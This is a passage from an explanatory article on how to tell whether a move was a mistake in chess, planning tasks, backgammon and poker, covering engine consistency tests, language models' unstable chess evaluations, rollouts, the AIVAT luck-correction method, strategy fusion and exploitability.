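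The main cause was the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Transforming the board changes that order, which can change which lines the search skips. Martin and colleagues modified the program to list corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this eliminated 95.4% of the differences in random positions and 64% of those in the Lichess positions. At depth 20, it eliminated only about 10% and 5%, although many of the remaining differences were tiny or occurred in positions where one side was winning easily.

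Martin and colleagues conclude that the contradictions are a feature of the search, not a bug, because fixing the move order would take computing time without making Stockfish stronger. This is reasonable advice for Stockfish's programmers, but it doesn't help someone who relies on one of the contradictory scores. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. With the colours swapped, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17, which is usually decisive. The scores settled only after depth 25, which is deeper than *LLM CHESS* searches when it grades moves.

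A metamorphic relation also has to be true. One of the relations in these Stockfish tests is that replacing a rook with a queen can't make a position worse for its owner. But suppose White has a king on h1 and a rook on c7, Black has only a king on a8, and Black is to move. Black has to play Kb8, and White then moves the rook to safety and wins. If the piece on c7 is a queen, Black is not in check but has no legal move, so the game is a draw by stalemate. An engine that correctly scored the queen position lower would violate the relation.

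### Bugs in learned policies

Researchers who test policies for planning tasks use a definition of "bug" that closely resembles regret. *Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, counts a situation as a bug only if another policy would have done better in it. If every road is blocked, a delivery robot's failure to reach its destination is not a bug. According to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as finding an optimal plan, so testers need a shortcut.

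Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, found one by comparing a situation s with an easier one, t. They worked with three single-player games resembling Atari games, and made situations easier by making the obstacles easier to avoid. If the policy does worse in t than in s, then t is a bug:

policy's result in t < policy's result in s ≤ best possible result in s ≤ best possible result in t

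A tester observes that a policy does worse in an easier state, t, than in a harder one. The best possible result in the harder state is at least as good as the policy's result there, and because t is easier, the best possible result in t is at least as good as that. So the policy does worse in t than it could have. For instance, if a policy steers a car safely past a wide wall but crashes after someone shortens the wall, the crash was avoidable.

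Unlike the check with colour-swapped boards, this one locates the failure somewhere after t, though it doesn't show which move was wrong. It also tests the policy's results rather than its predictions, so a policy can't pass by giving every situation the same value. The argument would be harder to apply to chess, because the result also depends on the opponent's replies, and t has to be easier against that particular opponent.

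### Language models and rotated boards

Consistency checks need only a program's answers, so they also work on commercial language models whose inner workings are secret. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to score chess positions in centipawns, giving each position as a line of text that lists the pieces row by row. They rotated boards without pawns by half a turn, reflected boards from left to right, swapped the colours, rewrote positions in ordinary English, and compared positions one move apart. They used 500 pairs of positions for each kind of change.

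For accuracy, they measured how far the models' scores were from those of Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10. For stability, they measured the gap between the two scores of a pair, or, for positions one move apart, how far the size of the change differed from Stockfish's. All figures in the table are averages in centipawns, and lower is better:

| Model | Distance from Stockfish, all sets | Stability error, without rotation | Distance from Stockfish, reflection set | Gap between reflected boards |
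|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 337 | 196 |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 359 | 181 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 396 | 95 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 449 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 653 | 747 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 559 | 517 |

The models rank almost identically on accuracy and stability, the first two columns of figures, with only the top two changing places. But a model can be much better at one than at the other. Kimi K2 Turbo's scores for a board and its reflection differed by less than a pawn on average, while its scores for the original boards were about four pawns away from Stockfish's. It was often wrong by a similar amount on both boards, which is a milder version of what happens with the function that scores every position as a draw.

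Every model became far less consistent on rotated boards. Hu and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if both scores were ordinary (not claims of a forced mate) and within 300 centipawns of each other. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, with 10.6% of pairs consistent, and DeepSeek Chat did worst, with 1.6%. The average gap is misleading here because it leaves out every pair without two ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average, 2,531 centipawns, but it was based on 366 pairs, while DeepSeek's average of 997 was based on only 32. GPT-5.1 had slightly more consistent pairs, 14 to DeepSeek's 8.

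Many of these failures had little to do with evaluating chess positions. The models gave no score for 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 before rotation. In 1,324 cases, the output described the position as illegal or impossible. In 818 of those, it listed more than one king for one side, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. Rotation puts White's pieces where the text usually lists Black's, and the models apparently misread the unfamiliar text.

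Also, 223 of the 500 rotated pairs were only approximately equivalent, because the original position allowed castling and the rotated one didn't. Hu and colleagues kept such pairs only if Stockfish's scores for the two positions differed by at most 80 centipawns, which is far too little to explain most of the failures.

The answers date from late 2025, and five of the six models answered without first writing out any reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned first but was among the least stable. The models differ in many other ways, so testing whether reasoning helps would require running the same model with and without it.

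## Moves under chance and hidden information

In chess or Go, a player who loses from a position that wasn't already lost has made a mistake, but a backgammon or poker player who loses may just have been unlucky.

Dice change the definition of value only slightly. A position before a roll is worth the average of the positions that can follow, weighted by probability, and a move is still a mistake if another legal move is worth more. But values can now fall anywhere between a loss and a win, so one move may win 60% of the time and another 55%, even though each game ends in a win or a loss.

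### How little one game proves

Suppose an observer knows that one of two moves wins 60% of games and the other 55%, but doesn't know which is which. A player makes one of them and wins. The win is very weak evidence that it was the better move, because it multiplies the odds by only 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09.

To tell the moves apart by their results, the observer has to see each of them played many times:

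n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

With about 1,500 games for each move, a test that wrongly reports a difference between equal moves 5% of the time will detect this difference 80% of the time. The two constants in the first bracket correspond to those two percentages. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many games.

The sum that relates regrets to results also includes a term for luck. Each roll's luck is how much it raised or lowered the position's value compared with an average roll, and the term adds this up over all the rolls. Luck averages zero over many games, but in one game it can easily outweigh all the regrets combined.

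Poker results can remain statistically uncertain even after tens of thousands of hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Professionals consider that margin huge, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

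A large enough gap in skill shows up in fewer games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) describes a program for Stratego, a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent can't see. The program played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two were equally skilled, the program would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 tries. That figure is only a rough guide, because it assumes independent games and Niemeijer was free to adapt from one game to the next. The program is very probably the stronger player, but its score doesn't identify any mistakes it made.

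### Backgammon rollouts

Backgammon analysts compare moves using rollouts, which Tesauro (1995) describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. A program starts from the position after each candidate move and plays the game to the end several thousand times with different dice rolls. The move with the best average result counts as correct, and the gap between its average and another move's average estimates the other move's regret.

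The averages still contain some luck. If the results of single games have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of an average over n games is s/√n, and the error of the difference between two such averages is √2 times larger. A backgammon win is worth one point, or two if the loser hasn't taken any checkers off the board, so 1.2 points is a plausible value for s:

| Games per move | Standard error of one average | Standard error of the difference |
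|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

A difference of 0.02 points between two moves is unreliable after 10,000 games for each move, but fairly reliable after 100,000. Analysts can also play out both moves with the same sequences of dice rolls, which cancels some of the luck.

Playing more games in a rollout reduces only the error that comes from the dice. The rollout measures how well a move does when a particular program plays both sides afterwards. If the program mishandles the positions a move leads to, that move will score too low however many games the program plays.

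### TD-Gammon and the opening slot

Opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 present some of the most common decisions in backgammon. Players usually use the larger number to bring a checker down from the middle of the board, then choose between two main ways to play the 1. The slot puts a lone checker on the player's 5-point, where a block would be very valuable, but an opponent who lands on a lone checker sends it back to the far end of the board. The split moves one of the two rearmost checkers forward a step, which risks little and gains a little. Of the opponent's 36 possible rolls, 15 hit the slotted checker, so the slot would often look like a mistake even if it were right.

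According to Robertie's *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (2006), players split for at least 150 years before the 1970s. Then a new generation that cared more about building blocks took over the tournaments, and by the end of the decade nearly everyone slotted.

Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from self-play, rated the split above the slot. Robertie published its rollouts in 1992, and a few top players tried the split with success. According to Tesauro, the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments by 1995.

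Some top players weren't convinced. Slotting leads to more back games, in which a player who has fallen behind holds positions deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a chance to hit. The early programs played back games badly, so their rollouts might have undervalued the slot. As later programs got better at back games, the slot gained value with all three rolls. By 2006, Robertie considered the slot correct with 2-1, but the split clearly correct with 4-1 and slightly better with 5-1. TD-Gammon's evaluation of 2-1 was therefore probably wrong, and a longer rollout with the same program would not have corrected it.

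Robertie explains the difference between the rolls by where the other checker lands. A 4-1 puts it on the 9-point, where 30 of the 36 possible rolls will make a good new block next turn, so there is no need to take risks. A 2-1 puts it on the 11-point, where it does little.

The program's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, but Tesauro had a good reason to trust its choices. The candidate moves in a position lead to similar positions, so most of the error is shared and doesn't affect the ranking. Less of the error was shared between the slot and the split, which differ by a single checker but lead to different kinds of game. The program was weaker in one kind, and this counted mostly against the slot.

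The same doubt applies to another of TD-Gammon's corrections. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated it better to use half of the roll to advance two rear checkers, by nearly a tenth of a point in its rollout. With 5,000 games for each play, that would be about four standard errors, so dice luck is an unlikely explanation. Most experts accepted this result and may well have been right, but the way to check it is to repeat the rollout with a program that plays differently.

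### Taking the luck out of poker

Nobody can ask a human professional to replay the same hand thousands of times. Poker researchers instead try to remove the luck from the hands that people did play. The AIVAT method of Burch and colleagues needs two things: the complete strategy of at least one player, usually a program, and a rough estimate of what each situation is worth to that player. It adjusts each hand as follows:

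1. Start with the chips that the program won or lost.
2. For every card that comes from the deck, subtract the luck, meaning the estimated value after this card minus the average over all the cards that could have come.
3. Do the same for the program's own random choices. Good poker strategies sometimes bet and sometimes check with the same cards, and which one happens is luck too.
4. Replace the program's actual private cards with all the private cards it could have held while making the same bets, weighted by their probability. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted in the same way.

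Suppose the next card is equally likely to be good or bad for the program, and the estimates are +6 chips after a good card and −4 after a bad one, for an average of +1. The good card comes, so the program has had 5 chips of luck. In this situation it bets a quarter of the time and checks otherwise, and this time it bets. The estimates are +9 after a bet and +5 after a check, for a weighted average of +6, so betting counts as another 3 chips of luck. If the program then wins 10 chips, steps 2 and 3 reduce this to 10 − 5 − 3 = 2.

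For step 4, suppose the program could have made the same bets with either of two hands, whose probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The more likely hand wins 10 chips at the end and the other loses 10. AIVAT starts from 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 chips, whichever hand the program actually held. It averages the estimates in the other steps over the possible hands in the same way.

The estimates don't have to be accurate. In the example, the correction for the card is −5 if it is good and +5 if it is bad, which averages zero. Corrections from any other pair of estimates would also average zero, so bad estimates remove less of the luck but don't bias the long-run result. In tests on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by about 68%. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needed roughly a tenth as many hands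 for the same certainty.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, applied the method to language models. They work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker training tools, and each model played 5,000 hands against the company's own program. Since they knew that program's strategy, the corrections remove its lucky cards and choices. These are the figures for two of the models, in big blinds per 100 hands:

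| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | +29.1 | −26.3 |
| Average over the program's possible hands | +5.5 | −26.0 |
| Luck with the cards | +9.6 | −11.4 |
| Luck with the program's random choices | +13.8 | +1.4 |
| Result after subtracting both kinds of luck | −17.8 | −16.0 |

GPT-5.4 won chips from the program and did far better than GPT-5.3. After the corrections, both models lost at about the same rate, with standard errors of 3 to 4. For comparison, a strong professional typically wins around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

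Better instructions seem to improve such models' play by more than the gap between those two. In *PokerSkill* (2026), the newer GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands to the same program when given an ordinary prompt, and 5.7 ± 2.1 when given a library of poker knowledge. The library without a language model lost 13.2 ± 1.9, so the model contributed too.

AIVAT is easy to abuse if someone chooses the value estimates after seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals. They found estimates under which all 14 participants won at more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss. Other estimates made any given player appear to have won, or to have lost, with overwhelming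 statistical significance. They conclude that researchers must choose the estimates before seeing the data.

Even a valid AIVAT result gives only a player's average over thousands of hands. GPT-5.4, for example, lost almost 18 big blinds per 100 hands, but that figure doesn't show which bets lost the chips.

### What the player could have known

To judge a single decision in poker, it is tempting to turn all the cards face up and see what would have been best. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent bets another 100. Calling costs 100 and wins 200 if the caller has the better hand, while folding ends the hand at no further cost. A player who will win 40% of the time gains on average

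0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = +20

Calling is right, but a commentator who can see both hands will judge it a mistake six times out of ten, each time with an apparent regret of 100 chips.

The player can't choose one action against strong hands and another against weak ones, because the player can't tell those positions apart. Game theorists call such a group of positions an information set. A move's value is its average over the information set, with each position weighted by its probability given everything the player has seen, including the opponent's bets.

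Averaging can correct the commentator's method in this case. A player who always calls has an average apparent regret of 0.6 × 100 = 60 chips, and one who always folds has 0.4 × 200 = 80. The difference of 20 chips is exactly what a player loses on average by folding instead of calling, although neither figure is a real regret. This works because the player has no further decision to make in the hand.

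### Strategy fusion

Many programs for card games deal the unseen cards at random, work out the best play for that deal with all cards visible, and average the results over many deals. This can rank moves wrongly when the player still has decisions to make.

Here is a small example. A card lies face down and is equally likely to be red or black. The player has three options:

- Stop and take 0.7 points.
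- Guess the card's colour on the next turn, for 1 point if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong.
- Pay 0.1 points to look at the card, then name its colour.

| Move | Best result if the card is red | Best result if it is black | Average of the two | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Look first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the card visible, the analysis chooses "red" when the card is red and "black" when it is black, so guessing seems to be worth a full point. A real player can't see the card, so they have to make the same guess in both cases and are right half the time. The analysis therefore ranks guessing first, although it is the worst move, and assigns no value to learning the card's color because it already has that information. Repeating the analysis over more deals wouldn't change the ranking.

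In a 1998 study of bridge, Frank and Basin described an error they called strategy fusion, in which the search combines a different plan for each possible deal into one plan that a player could follow only by seeing the hidden cards.

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, measured how well such a search plays gin rummy, in which players collect sets and runs of cards. Its opponent was a fixed expert program that arranges its own hand perfectly and follows simple rules for everything else. One version of the search dealt the unseen cards again before every rollout, and the other could see the real ones. These are their win rates against the expert:

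| Rollouts per move | Unseen cards dealt again | Real cards visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 41% |
| 120 | 26% | 85% |

The version that saw the cards did better with 10 rollouts than the redealing search did with 120. The gap between 26% and 85% reflects more than the value of knowing the opponent's hand, since seeing the real cards also removes strategy fusion, as Kelidari and colleagues point out. The redealing search also treated every possible hand as equally likely, although an opponent's draws and discards reveal something about their hand. The win rate was still rising at 120 rollouts, which is a small budget.

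If an analyst used a search that sees the hidden cards to grade one that doesn't, many of the moves marked as mistakes would be the best a player could make without seeing those cards. Extra information also doesn't always improve play. A neural network trained with the opponent's hand as an input won 24.7% of games against the expert, compared with 25.5% for the same kind of network without that input.

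### A bluff the size of the pot

Even a correct average over the hidden cards may not show whether a move was a mistake. To calculate that a call wins 40% of the time, the caller has to know how often the opponent would have made the same bet with a weak hand. Sokota and colleagues make the general point that the value of a decision depends on what the players would have done in situations that didn't arise.

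Suppose a poker hand is down to its last bet, with a pot of 1. The bettor holds either a sure winner or a sure loser, each half the time, and the opponent can't tell which. The bettor can check or bet 1. After a check, the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the opponent calls or folds.

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The frequencies follow from making each player indifferent:

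- If a share b of the bets are bluffs, calling wins 2 with probability b and loses 1 otherwise. It breaks even when 2b = 1 − b, so b = 1/3.
- If the opponent calls with probability c, a bluff wins the pot of 1 with probability 1 − c and loses 1 with probability c. It breaks even when c = 1/2.

So the bettor bets every winner and half of the losers, which makes one bet in three a bluff. The opponent calls half the time. If bluffs were rarer, the opponent would do better by always folding, and the bettor could then profit by bluffing more. If bluffs were more common, the opponent would always call.

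Suppose the bettor bluffs once and gets called. The bluff lost a chip, but against this opponent bluffing and checking with a loser are both worth exactly zero on average, so neither has any regret. The equilibrium strategy includes both, so the single bluff was neither right nor wrong, and only how often the bettor bluffs can be wrong.

If the opponent is known to call less than half the time, bluffing is worth more than checking. That judgement is specific to that opponent and needs evidence about them.

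Checking how often a player bluffs takes many hands. To distinguish a player who bluffs with 60% of losing hands from one who bluffs with 50%, an observer needs about 200 losing hands in equivalent situations, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before. If the player is a program whose policy is open to inspection, the observer can read the probability of a bluff directly from the policy.

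Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake on this basis. A value mistake is an action that the equilibrium strategy never takes and that loses chips against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that the equilibrium strategy sometimes takes, but that the player takes too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, every throw breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, so no throw is a value mistake, but a player who always throws rock is still making a frequency mistake.

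The language models in the benchmark seem to make both kinds. Before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 re-raised an opponent's raise only with the very best starting hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised. The benchmark's program doesn't exploit the pattern, because it plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponents.

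### Exploitability

Exploitability measures what frequency mistakes can cost. It is the difference between what an equilibrium strategy guarantees and what a given strategy earns against the opponent best suited to beat it. In the bluffing example, let q be the share of losing hands with which the bettor bluffs. The bettor earns 1 − q/2 on average if the opponent always calls, and (1 + q)/2 if the opponent always folds:

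| Losers bluffed (q) | Bluffs among all bets | Earned if opponent always calls | Earned if opponent always folds | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 43% | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The bettor in every row earns 0.75 against an equilibrium player, who calls half the time, so a match against that player would never show that the bettor in the first or last row is easy to exploit.

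In a small game, a computer can calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. It holds the strategy fixed and works backward from the end of the game to find the opponent's best actions. At each of the opponent's information sets, it weights the possible hidden cards by how often the fixed strategy would have reached that point with them, then picks the action with the best average result. Together, these actions form the best response, and its winnings give the exploitability. Kelidari and colleagues report an exploitability of 0.026 for a near-equilibrium strategy in Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game used in research. By comparison, random play loses about 0.78 per hand to that strategy.

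Full-size poker is far too large to calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly, so researchers look for a lower bound. If an opponent wins a certain amount on average against the strategy, the strategy is exploitable by at least that amount. The opponent can be simple. One method, called local best response, tracks the hands the program might hold and picks the action that looks best assuming the opponent will only check or call for the rest of the hand.

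Trained adversaries also give a lower bound on exploitability in Go. KataGo averaged about −0.95 per game against the adversary that beat it in 97.3% of games, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. If the two programs played each colour equally often, an equilibrium player would have averaged at least 0, so KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. A failed attack proves much less, because a better attacker might still succeed.

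### Moves that are mistakes against anyone

Some moves can be judged individually even under hidden information. An action is dominated if another action never does worse, whatever the hidden cards and the opponent's play, and sometimes does better. In the bluffing example, checking with the sure winner earns 1, while betting earns 1 if the opponent folds and 2 if the opponent calls. Checking is therefore a mistake at any frequency, regardless of what is known about the opponent.

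Calling a move a value mistake is a slightly weaker criticism, because the move loses against a perfect opponent but may be the best choice against a bad one, like a trap in chess.

An agent's confused explanation of a move doesn't prove that the move was either optimal or mistaken. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its starting hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. In one example from Provost and colleagues, it called a bet with a queen and a nine that it wrongly thought were suited. The call may still have been right with its actual cards, but an analyst would have to check that separately.

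### Where equilibrium strategies can play badly

A strategy with zero exploitability can still contain mistakes, as a weak solution of a game can, because it guarantees only the result from the starting position. In the small tree of the first section, the first player could get a draw with move B. If there were also a move C, after which the opponent could choose between winning and drawing, choosing the draw would be a mistake. But the first player would gain nothing by switching from B to C, so that mistake can be part of an equilibrium strategy.

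Subgame perfection is a stricter standard than unexploitability because it requires good play from every position, including those that optimal play would never reach. A surprising move after an opponent's blunder needs a separate check, even if the program that made it is close to unexploitable overall.

### Pluribus and games with more than two players

In a two-player game with opposed interests, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives this guarantee as the main appeal of such strategies, and notes that it doesn't hold with more players.

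A simple game shows why. Three players each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1 point. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, since anyone who switches alone pays 2 points. But if two players switch to tails, the one who sticks to heads pays 2 points. Choosing at random, which is part of another equilibrium, doesn't help much. Against two opponents who always match each other, a random player is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 point per game on average.

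The other two players don't have to conspire. "Everyone chooses tails" is also an equilibrium, and two players who happen to follow it will beat a third who follows "everyone chooses heads". So whether heads is a mistake depends on what the others choose as well as on the rules.

No theorem guarantees that Pluribus won't lose at six-player poker, so the evidence for its strength comes from its results. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands in chips, with a standard error of 8.8, according to Kim and Sandholm. After AIVAT corrected for luck, the estimate became a win of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. A program that only broke even would do at least that well about 3% of the time. Without the correction, the same precision would have required about twelve times as many hands.

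Sandholm is one of Pluribus's two creators, and he and Kim regard the AIVAT result as proof that Pluribus was superhuman. The result is good evidence that it was better than the professionals it faced, given how they played at the time. To judge whether one of its more unusual bets was a mistake, an analyst has to assume something about how all five opponents would respond, and a different assumption can reverse the answer.
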